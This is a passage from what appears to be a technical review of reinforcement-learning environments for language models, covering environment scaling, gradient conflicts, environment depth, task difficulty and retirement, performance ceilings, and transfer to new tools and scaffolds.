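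Evidence on longer tasks is also missing. Attempts in He and colleagues' experiments averaged about three steps in mathematics and 18 in software repair, where each attempt took about 11,000 tokens. The founders of Mechanize estimated in 2025 that an attempt at a frontier task takes about 100,000 tokens. A longer task gives the model more chances to make an early mistake that ruins the result, so more attempts or more frequent feedback could help more than the short tasks suggest.

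In June 2026, Li and colleagues still listed the scaling laws of environments as a question for future research. Experiments since then are good evidence that a small model trained on thousands of tasks benefits from a greater variety of environments. To show the same for a frontier model, a laboratory would need to vary the number of environments while keeping the base model, tasks, attempts and computing power the same. The closest public evidence from a much larger model is DeepSeek-AI's comparison of V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, which changed several of these at once.

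## When does adding environments fail to help?

Nearly all the scaling curves above rise, some slowly. In the summer of 2026, two groups published experiments in which adding environments, or training on the wrong kind, made a model worse.

### Two hundred visual environments

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that performance did not rise steadily as they added training environments, and it fell at some environment counts. They assembled 200 environments from existing collections, each shown to the model as an image. Many are games and puzzles, such as Othello, Sudoku and Rush Hour. Some environments require a single answer and others a series of moves. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, on larger and larger sets of these environments. Each run had 7,680 tasks, with 16 attempts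 at each.

When the total number of training tasks is fixed, adding environments leaves fewer tasks for each, from 384 with 20 environments to 48 with 160. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 256 tasks per environment, so the total grew with the number of environments. Success in familiar environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160, even though the larger run had four times as much training. In 30 environments not used in training, success peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160.

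This is better evidence of a real problem than the fixed-budget result. However, each set included every environment from the smaller sets, so a few harmful environments added after the 60th could have lowered every later score.

### Conflicting gradients

To study the cause, Zhu and colleagues made two versions of each of six environments, one with images and one that described the same state in text. They compared models trained on a single environment with one model trained on all six.

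| Environment | Images: alone | Images: together | Text: alone | Text: together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Sudoku | 72.9% | 59.1% | 82.1% | 80.2% |
| Tic-tac-toe questions | 45.1% | 39.3% | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| Counting rectangles | 56.0% | 51.5% | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Spiral matrix | 43.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| Rotating a matrix | 45.0% | 42.5% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| Addition table | 27.8% | 26.1% | 37.5% | 36.1% |
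| **Average** | **48.4%** | **43.2%** | **70.4%** | **69.5%** |

Compared with training a specialist for each environment, mixed training lowered the average score by 10.7% with images and 1.3% with text. Sudoku accounts for almost half of the visual loss, and without it the loss is about 8%. The mixed model had only a sixth as much practice in each environment as the specialists. The text model had equally little practice and lost little, so reduced practice explains the visual loss only if learning from images takes more practice. Even with images, mixed training nearly doubled the untrained model's average of 22.1%.

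The researchers attribute the loss partly to conflicting gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises its expected score fastest. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients for two environments, a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_i$ changes the expected score in environment $j$ by about $\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$. When that product is negative, learning in one environment undoes some of the learning in the other. Cosine similarity measures the agreement without regard to the gradients' size:

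$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. The visual versions had more extreme values than the text versions, including several that were strongly negative.

Training on one environment can raise or lower a model's score on another. Training on matrix rotation raised the visual score on spiral matrices from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly more than training on spiral matrices did. Training on tic-tac-toe lowered the rotation score from 25.0% to 22.1%.

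Reinforcement learning may cause less interference than supervised training. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and code, all in text. With reinforcement learning, the weight changes for different subjects were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of around 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more for supervised training. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so any direction shared by all the attempts cancels out. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) adds that the advantages shrink as training stabilizes, which makes the updates smaller. Both explanations fit the small loss in text, but the visual models also learned by GRPO, so GRPO doesn't always prevent interference.

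### Evidence that mixing works

Larger training runs have mixed very different environments successfully. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes training on 21 environments at once, in areas such as mathematics, code, safety and agent work. Training on all of them together gave stable gains, whereas training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. Several studies reviewed in *RISED* (2026) also found that joint training can match separate specialist models.

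These runs are much larger than the visual experiments. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a batch size of 8,192 with 16 attempts per task. If the batch size counts tasks, one batch is bigger than an entire 7,680-task run, and if it counts attempts, that run would fill 15 batches.

The order of training can also create apparent conflicts between tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026) compared two ways of training a model on four types of task. The reward collapsed when each update used 32 tasks of one type, but training stayed stable when each update used eight tasks of every type. With single-type updates, the copy of the model that generated attempts received new weights only after training had covered all four types, so some updates learned from an outdated model's attempts.

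### Choosing 30 environments from the pool

Zhu and colleagues also developed a way to choose environments by the abilities they exercise. They collected 40 attempts at each environment, half from the 4B model and half from the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 divided the attempts into steps and labelled the ability that each step used, such as planning a path. This produced a list of 72 core abilities. Starting with an empty set $S$, the method repeatedly adds the environment $e$ with the largest gain:

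$$\text{Gain}(e \mid S) = \text{new coverage} - \text{redundancy} - \text{conflict}$$

New coverage counts the abilities that a candidate environment exercises and the chosen environments don't, giving core abilities more weight. Redundancy is the candidate's highest similarity to any chosen environment, and conflict is its strongest negative cosine similarity with any of them. Thirty environments were enough to cover every core ability.

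The table shows the 4B model's results in the 30 held-out environments. The multi-step figure is an average score rather than a success rate.

| Training set | Tasks used | Single-answer success | Multi-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 13.8% | 9.5 |
| 30 environments chosen at random within categories | 7,680 | 17.9% | 7.1 |
| All 170 available environments | 7,680 | 17.6% | 8.3 |
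| All 170, with more training | 43,520 | 20.5% | 9.8 |
| 30 environments chosen by ability | 7,680 | 21.0% | 12.2 |

With the same budget, the selected environments beat the full pool on both measures. With more training, the full pool almost matched the selected set on single-answer tasks, so much of its disadvantage there was due to too little training. The selected set still scored clearly higher on multi-step tasks. Without the conflict term, the method chose 34 environments and the multi-step score fell to 6.8, which is worse than with no training.

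Choosing environments that looked different was less effective. Selection by written description scored 16.3% and 8.3, and selection by code scored 18.6% and 9.9. Two environments can have very different descriptions but exercise the same abilities.

Choosing and training on the selected set takes more compute than the table suggests. Measuring gradients took 1,600 attempts per environment, or 320,000 for a pool of 200, while the training run used about 123,000. A developer can spread the compute used for selection over several models, since the same selection also helped an 8B model and a model from another family.

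This table is also hard to reconcile with the earlier curve. That curve reached 36.4% on what should be the same held-out environments, using 60 environments and twice as much training as the selected set. Either the curve uses a different measure, or a larger unselected set did much better than the selected one.

Some environments were too hard at first because the model couldn't read the state from the image. When the researchers supplied text hints and gradually withdrew them while making the puzzles larger, the multi-step score for the same 30 environments rose from 12.2 to 16.8.

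### Shallow and deep environments

An environment can also fail to help because of what it lacks. In *Echoverse* (July 2026), Pandya, Gupta and colleagues studied this at Microsoft Research using copies of applications such as email, banking and a lodging marketplace. They call an environment deep if a user can complete every workflow its tasks require through the interface, and each workflow leaves a result in the database that a grader can check. For example, cancelling a meeting should remove it from both participants' calendars.

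An environment's depth depends on whether it supports what its tasks require. A banking app can be deep even if it lacks a feature that no task uses. A booking site that can't record the number of guests is shallow if its tasks require that feature, even if the site has many pages.

To test whether depth matters, the researchers built shallow and deep versions of environments for two websites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face. They trained one model on each version and tested both on the live sites.

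| Website | Before this training | After shallow training | After deep training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

One proposed explanation is that shallow environments don't penalize bad habits, such as repeating an action that does nothing. On the live Hugging Face site, the model ran out of steps on 9 of 37 tasks after deep training, down from 15.

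The Allrecipes result is fragile because the tests had only a few dozen tasks per site. With 40 tasks, a five-point drop would be two tasks. The comparison also changed the tasks along with the software. Tasks in the shallow versions were short and self-contained, while in the deep versions early actions affected later steps. The training sets were similar in size but not matched. Pandya and colleagues present the result as evidence that shallow training can do harm, not as an estimate of how much depth helps.

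### Repairing environments and adding new ones

In the lodging application, a faulty control prevented the model from setting the number of guests, so it couldn't complete many bookings correctly. Fixing the control raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. The score of the model trained on the application rose from 16.2% to 38.5% over two rounds of repairs to the application, its tasks and its graders.

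Those scores come from different tests. Pandya and colleagues measured each model in its own version of the application, and the repairs made new tasks possible. The increase therefore reflects both better training and a better test, and no single repair accounts for it.

They also compared adding environments with adding successful attempts as demonstrations. Going from 6,400 to 20,000 demonstrations in the same environments kept improving scores in the copied applications. On live websites, however, the WebVoyager benchmark score barely moved, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. The WebVoyager score kept rising as they added environments, up to all twelve, but the total gain was modest, since the model had scored 50.9% before training on any of them.

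All of these *Echoverse* results come from supervised training on GPT-5.4's successful attempts. Separately, the researchers took the model trained on all twelve environments and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 353 tasks in five of them, which raised its score on 125 held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. This shows that the environments work for reinforcement learning, but the run didn't vary their depth or number. A model trained with supervision copies the habits in its demonstrations, so shallow environments may affect reinforcement learning differently.

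Some evidence from reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion, though it comes from text puzzles. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, combining environments helped a 14B model, as it had the 4B model described earlier. The 14B model scored 50.2 after training on 50 combined environments and 48.8 after training on 300 separate ones.

### Why other experiments found smooth curves

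The mathematics experiments by He and colleagues, which produced the steepest of their three exponents for environments, differ from the visual experiments in several ways.

| | He and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a new environment changed | The tools and rules around the same mathematics problems | The game or puzzle, along with its tasks |
| Total attempts per run | About 2 million | About 123,000 with the fixed budget |
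| Attempts per environment in the largest set | 8,000 | About 720 with the fixed budget, 4,096 with the larger one |

He et al. kept total training fixed too, but used enough that the model still got plenty of practice in each of 256 environments. They also checked that difficulty stayed about the same as the sets grew. Before training, the model's chance of at least one success in eight attempts was between 18.6% and 19.9% for every set.

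The amount of practice can't explain everything, because the visual scores still fell with 4,096 attempts per environment. What counted as a new environment probably also matters. He and colleagues mostly varied how a model used Python to solve the same problems, so lessons from one environment were likely to help in the next, whereas learning Othello may do nothing for reading a circuit diagram. Their software and app experiments did add new repositories and applications, but no more than 11, all within the same kind of work.

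They also removed duplicates before counting. Their generator produced 2,048 mathematics environments, of which only 256 met their definition of a new environment. A developer who counted all 2,048 would overstate the variety eightfold. Even this strict definition doesn't measure whether environments exercise different abilities, which the selection method for the visual pool tried to measure.

Quality checks explain part of the contrast with *Echoverse*. In their comparison of synthetic data, He and colleagues discarded environments that didn't run or whose graders didn't work. Pandya and colleagues required an application to pass at least 95% of its automated checks before they created its full set of tasks, and then required at least 95% of those tasks to pass verification. Their finding that more environments kept helping therefore applies to environments that had passed these checks.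 Conflicts are harder to screen for, because two environments can each work correctly and still interfere when a model trains on both.

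## How fast does a model use up its training tasks?

A task becomes less useful as the model gets better at it, and the model learns almost nothing from a task it always passes. The developer then has to find new tasks, make the old ones harder or accept slower improvement.

### The chance of getting a useful group

GRPO needs mixed groups, which include both successes and failures. For a task with pass rate $p$ and a group of $G$ attempts, the chance of a mixed group is one minus the chance of a unanimous one:

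$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts has about a 15% chance of including both passes and failures, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The formula gives the same result for pass rates of 2% and 98%, but as the model improves, the task at 2% becomes more useful, while the task at 98% loses its remaining usefulness.

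Larger groups make hard tasks usable, but they use attempts inefficiently. At a 2% pass rate, 64 attempts split into eight groups of eight would produce 1.2 mixed groups on average, compared with 0.73 from a single group of 64. This may help explain why *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the best group size was smaller for hard problems than for easier ones. The paper's own explanation is that very large groups use too much computing power on problems the model never solves, leaving less for further updates.

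Training can also make a model's attempts more alike. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 test questions and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. A model that always chooses the same strategy is more likely to pass every time or fail every time, which leaves fewer mixed groups.

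This narrowing can remove rare successes on hard problems. On most of the mathematics tests, the trained model did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts than the original model. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. A developer therefore can't assume that every task that is too hard now will become learnable later in the run.

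### When to keep a task and when to retire it

Besides the minimum pass rate of 2% to 3% mentioned earlier, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, since some of the tasks at 0% become learnable as training continues. A developer might then discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

Some developers set a narrower range before training starts. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many have kept only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's rewards barely improved when it trained on an unfiltered mathematics collection. Rewards rose when the researchers kept only problems that the model had solved one to four times in eight attempts.

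A filter applied only at the start goes out of date as the model learns. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) therefore describes a system that sorts problems into easy, normal and hard pools by the solve rates it observes during training. The developers can change how many problems come from each pool, and the system discards groups of attempts that all receive the same reward.

When a model solves a task 70% of the time, a group of eight attempts is still mixed 94% of the time, so the formula alone doesn't justify retiring the task. A better reason is that the model has more left to learn from harder tasks. In one experiment, Cheng, Xie and colleagues took a mixture of harder problems and added some that the starting model solved 60% to 90% of the time. The extra problems didn't help and sometimes hurt performance.

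When the same researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed 128 times in a row, it got much worse at easier ones. Adding problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time largely prevented this and only slightly reduced its performance on the hard ones. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a possible example of the same effect. Keeping only problems with pass rates between 30% and 70% generally improved results on harder tests, but accuracy on the easiest level of one benchmark fell from 88.4% to 83.7%. Judging by the percentages, this level probably had 43 problems, which would make the drop only two problems.

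Filtering can also shrink a collection considerably before training begins. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a pool of 14,399 command-line environments. The researchers removed those that a judging model found faulty, then those that a capable agent couldn't solve. About 3,500 remained, roughly a quarter.

### Problems that get harder as the model improves

A developer can replace a task with a harder version instead of retiring it. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments that do this automatically, drawing on programming competitions, mathematics, logic puzzles and classic algorithms. Each environment has a text template, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty level, and a grader. The model has to reason its way to an answer without running code.

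In the sorting environment, the list at level $d$ has roughly $3 \times 1.1^d$ numbers, so it grows from three at level 0 to about 20 at level 20. Other environments add vertices to a graph or enlarge a Sudoku grid.

Training starts at level 0 in every environment. After enough attempts at the highest level reached so far, the system adds the next level if the model's accuracy is at least 90%. It draws problems only from the four highest levels, so the easiest ones gradually drop out. Each environment has its own level, because level 5 in Sudoku isn't comparable to level 5 in sorting.

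The researchers tested whether this adjustment matters by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and on multiplication with fixed ranges of difficulty. With only levels 0 and 1, the model eventually mastered every problem and the share of mixed groups fell to zero. A range from 0 to 100 left few problems at a suitable difficulty, as expected when a level-100 list has about 41,000 numbers. A range from 0 to 20 did no better than adaptive difficulty, even though it matched the test problems.

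Choosing a good fixed range of difficulty is harder with many environments. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the highest level the model had reached varied from 0 to 12 across them, so in some it hadn't yet mastered the easiest level.

The researchers also trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments held out of training. All four models became more accurate with each larger set. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain why training on one environment gave the lowest accuracy.

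ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had levelled off in performance after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. The table shows what further training added to its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic.

| Further training | GPU-hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 adaptive environments | About 1,100 | 3.37 points |
| The original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |

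The new environments produced more than 20 times as much improvement per GPU-hour as the old tasks. This is good evidence that the model could still learn but was no longer learning much from its old tasks. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from adaptive difficulty, because the problems were also new to the model. A run on the same 400 environments at fixed difficulty would have separated the two effects. The researchers made that comparison with 256 environments, and adaptive difficulty did better, but they measured the results on their own held-out problems instead of the six outside tests.

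### How often can a model repeat the same tasks?

The ProRL model used up its tasks after very long training. Other experiments suggest that a model can repeat tasks many times before using them up.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with GRPO. They kept the total amount of training constant while reducing the number of different problems. Training on each problem 25 times worked about as well as training once each on 25 times as many problems. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted to its training problems and did worse on new ones.

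Repeating pretraining text becomes less useful sooner than repeating training tasks. Research reviewed in *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same text, although selected or synthetic text can sometimes be repeated more. A likely reason is that the model writes new attempts each time it returns to a task, so it learns from different text even when the problem is the same.

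Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on only one question, about wind pressure on a sail. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to about 74%, close to the result from training on 1,209 problems. The model mastered the question within 100 steps, or about 100,000 attempts, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps afterwards.

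However, much of this gain didn't come from learning to solve the question. The researchers had also rewarded variety in the model's output, and when they kept only that reward and removed the grading, the MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%. They found that some of the improvement came from fixing the format of answers, so the training partly taught the model to display an ability it already had. Without the reward for variety, the model improved little after about step 150, which fits the formula for mixed groups.

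Adding training problems helped more when the starting model had already learned to reason at length. For a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, training on one problem raised the score on the AMC 2023 mathematics contest from 60.9% to 71.6%, while training on 1,209 problems raised it to 80.6%. One problem may be enough to bring out skills the model already has, but further improvement seems to require more problems.

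Small collections also limit how much computing power a developer can use productively. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared sets of 500 and 6,000 problems. Performance kept improving up to groups of 512 attempts with the larger set, but with the smaller one, groups of 512 caused overfitting and groups of 256 worked best.

There is much less evidence about agents. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model trained on 363 office tasks. Successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 turns. A second pass through the tasks did not improve performance, and by the third it had declined. The researchers interpret this as overfitting and suggest that new tasks would be more useful than repeated ones.

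Mehta and colleagues' result doesn't establish that long tasks stop being useful for training after one pass. The model's score on its training tasks fell during the second pass, whereas a model that had memorized them should have scored higher. Unstable training could also explain the decline. Before reinforcement learning began, the model had already learned from 3,000 demonstrations of the same tasks, about eight per task. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training tasks, and they didn't compare repeated tasks with new ones.

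### Ceilings on improvement

If repeated practice helps less and less, it may be possible to estimate the score at which a run will stop improving. For Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, this was a way to choose a training method without running every candidate to the end. They fitted the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

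Here $R_C$ is the pass rate on held-out problems after training with computing power $C$, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start of the curve. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. For the finished training method, ScaleRL, $B$ was about 2. On that curve, doubling the computing power from the midpoint raises the gain from 50% to 80% of the maximum. A second doubling raises it to 94%, and a third to 98%.

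The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, passing through them repeatedly. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the next 50,000. In their comparison of methods, ScaleRL had a fitted ceiling of 61%.

The ceiling was much higher with a larger model, or when attempts could run to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. Larger batches and a different loss function (the formula that turns scores into weight changes) also raised it. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a low ceiling can reflect a numerical problem instead of a shortage of tasks. Other choices, such as how to rescale the advantages, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

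The effect of retiring tasks is less clear. When Khatri and colleagues permanently removed problems once their pass rate reached 90%, the fitted ceiling rose. But they concluded overall that the choice and ordering of problems mainly affect speed. When they removed the components of ScaleRL one at a time, most versions ended with similar ceilings. Repeated runs of the same method differed by about two percentage points, so small differences in the ceiling mean little.

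They didn't test whether different tasks would raise the ceiling, because their formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training data. The review *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists training data and grader quality among the things that can raise the ceiling. The ProRL result supports this, since a model that had levelled off on one collection improved on another.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* warns that the height of a ceiling can't be estimated reliably until the run's curve flattens. Cheng, Huang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fitting two curves to the first 200 steps of two runs. Both curves fitted the data almost perfectly, but one approached a ceiling while the other kept rising by the same amount whenever computing power doubled.

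The researchers then continued the runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computing power. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the model trained on mathematics and 5,000 programming problems levelled off, in line with the curve that had one. A good fit to the early part of a run therefore doesn't show that a ceiling exists, let alone where it is. Even the accurate prediction by Khatri and colleagues covered only one doubling of computing power, on problems similar to those used in training.

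### Tasks with adjustable difficulty

A developer can most easily make a task harder when a program can enlarge the problem and still check the answer. The RLVE integration environment, for example, generates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The grader only has to differentiate the model's answer, which remains easy even when the integration is very hard. Sudoku and many graph problems also stay easy to check as they become harder to solve. Research on open-ended learning used adjustable environments of this kind before developers used them to train language models.

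Developers can also adjust tool-use tasks such as DeepSeek-AI's travel planning, but less freely. Each added condition can introduce a contradiction or an impossible requirement, so the pipeline has to check every new version. Developers can also ask for a larger change to a software project, but that change needs new tests and evidence that a correct solution exists.

A developer can't adjust the difficulty of a bug taken from a project's history, so once the model can fix it reliably, the developer needs another one. Difficulty is even harder to control in creative writing and open-ended research, where no program can fully judge the result. A longer report isn't necessarily harder to write, and adding requirements may make the work more tedious without demanding better judgment. Zeng and colleagues describe adaptive environments for such work as an open research problem.

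Adjustable difficulty also doesn't remove the need for new environments. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading models build environments automatically, but had trouble getting clear instructions, varied problems and reliable graders without human help. They wrote all 400 environments by hand, so adding another took expert work, even though the problems within each one are unlimited.

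## Do skills learned in built environments carry over to other work?

A developer who pays for a copy of a shop's support desk rarely cares about that one shop. The point is to make the model better at support work, or at office work in general, so the value of the copy depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks or environments that the model didn't train on. Transfer can mean several things. Suppose a model has practised refund requests at one simulated shop:

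- **New tasks in a known environment:** it handles refund requests it hasn't seen, at the same shop and with the same tools.
- **New environments of a known kind:** it handles requests at another shop or an airline, with different tools and policies.
- **A new scaffold:** it does similar work, but the software around it presents the tools, instructions and history differently.
- **Real work:** it does the job for an employer whose customers, files and standards nobody arranged for training.

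There is a lot of evidence about whether skills carry over to new tasks, but much less about real work. Some experiments described earlier also tested models in new environments. RLVE's models, for example, improved in held-out environments, but the same researchers wrote both these and the training environments in the same format. Benchmarks built by other people are a harder test.

### Unfamiliar tools

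To test this for *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek-AI took a version of the model that had finished supervised fine-tuning and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using only synthetic general tasks such as the trip planning described earlier. The model worked without long chains of thought, so longer reasoning couldn't explain any gain. Its scores rose substantially on three benchmarks: τ²-bench, which simulates customer service conversations, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test the use of tools through the Model Context Protocol. The reinforcement learning hadn't used these benchmarks' environments or tools.

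For comparison, DeepSeek-AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier model whose reinforcement learning used only search and code environments. That training didn't improve scores on the three benchmarks. Practice with a real search engine and real software projects therefore helped less with unfamiliar tools than practice with invented databases did. A likely reason is that in both the invented tasks and the benchmarks, a model calls a series of small functions and has to satisfy several conditions at once.

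The comparison is limited because DeepSeek-AI shows the scores only as curves on a graph and doesn't state whether the two models had the same amount of training. Still, the result counts against the idea that agent training of any kind produces general agent skills.

### A simulated support desk

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether skills learned in a single detailed environment transfer to other work. The researchers are at Surge AI, which sells environments and so has an interest in the result. The environment, Corecraft, simulates customer support at a fictional online seller of computer parts. It has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including orders, warranties and compatibility rules, and 23 tools for using them. Experts wrote the tasks and criteria for each. A judging model checks the final response against the criteria, and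 the reward is the share of them that the response meets.

The environment is awkward in the same ways as real office software. For example, one search tool returns at most ten results without warning that there are more. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for all of a product's November orders, it got ten, going back only to November 18, and reported them as the full list. A model that learns to suspect that a list of exactly ten results is incomplete has learned something useful in many other programs.

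Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in a single pass. They then tested it on 150 held-out Corecraft tasks and on benchmarks outside Corecraft.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
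| BFCL, several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL, single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The retail test is close to Corecraft in subject. Toolathlon is more interesting because its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading students' assignments. The gain on Toolathlon was 6.8 points, more than half the gain on Corecraft and well above the variation between runs.

On held-out Corecraft tasks, the trained GLM 4.6 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about ten points, but that lead did not carry over to Toolathlon. The trained model scored 25.6% there, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 38.6% for Claude. The two groups ran Toolathlon separately, so the 13-point gap is only approximate, but a buyer who judged the trained model by its Corecraft score would badly overestimate it.

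Mehta and colleagues suggest that the transfer came from expert criteria, varied tasks and realistic workflows. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they trained one model on one environment and didn't try a cheaper or cruder version. DeepSeek-AI also got transfer to τ²-bench using tasks that no expert wrote. Expert-written tasks may each produce more transfer, but nobody has compared the two kinds directly.

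### A different scaffold

Users often run a model in a scaffold that its developer didn't train it in. Bai, Song and colleagues (October 2026) measured the effect of this in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They divided a scaffold into five parts: the instructions to the model, the tools, the format of returned results, the handling of past messages and the prescribed order of work. They wrote three versions of each part, which gives $3^5 = 243$ possible scaffolds. In one version of the tools, for example, the names are meaningless codes and some of the tools do nothing.

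They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two different parts appeared exactly twice. Models trained on the same set of about 13,500 tasks involving files in a workspace, whether in one scaffold or 18. The researchers then tested the models on new tasks in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they hadn't used in training. The table gives average success on three benchmarks after training with GRPO.

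| Training | 4B model, new combinations | 4B model, Claude Code | 30B model, new combinations | 30B model, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 24.5% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| One scaffold | 31.1% | 28.6% | 39.1% | 35.4% |
| 18 scaffolds | 40.9% | 37.2% | 44.4% | 41.2% |

Claude Code is a better test than the new combinations, because those consist entirely of parts used in training. Training in one scaffold raised the 4B model's score in Claude Code by only 4 points, while training in 18 scaffolds raised it by 13. On one of the three benchmarks, a set of professional tasks, the 4B model scored slightly lower in Claude Code after training in one scaffold than before that training.

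Some of what a model learns is specific to the scaffold it trained in. On the benchmark closest to the training tasks, the 30B model trained in one scaffold scored 59.8% in that scaffold but only 48.1% in the new combinations. Training in 18 scaffolds raised the score in the new combinations to 58.6% and barely lowered the score in the original scaffold, to 59.6%.

More variety wasn't always better. With the same amount of training, the 4B model did worse after training in all 243 scaffolds than in the selected 18, even though the 243 included the ones used for testing. The visual environments described earlier showed a similar pattern, and too little practice in each setting may partly explain both results. When Bai and colleagues trained the 4B model with proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO, the advantage of 18 scaffolds over one in new combinations was 3.6 points rather than 9.8.

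DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified under several scaffolds, which suggests that large models with broader training may depend less on one scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, without long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 37.1% in Claude Code and 39.3% in the benchmark's own scaffold.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even when skills clearly carry over to other work, reinforcement learning may have taught the model to do new things, or only made it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the pretrained model's abilities limit what training can achieve, however many environments are used.

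The dispute turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Researchers usually sample a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the successes, $c$, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures. With two successes in 64 attempts, pass@1 is 3% and pass@8 is 24%.

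Pass@$k$ mostly reflects reliability when $k$ is small, and how many problems the model can ever solve when $k$ is large. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 60 of them 60% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 36%, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 60%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, across several model families and training algorithms. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts per problem, but the base models did better when allowed many. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can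 do. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger teacher, can add new patterns of reasoning.

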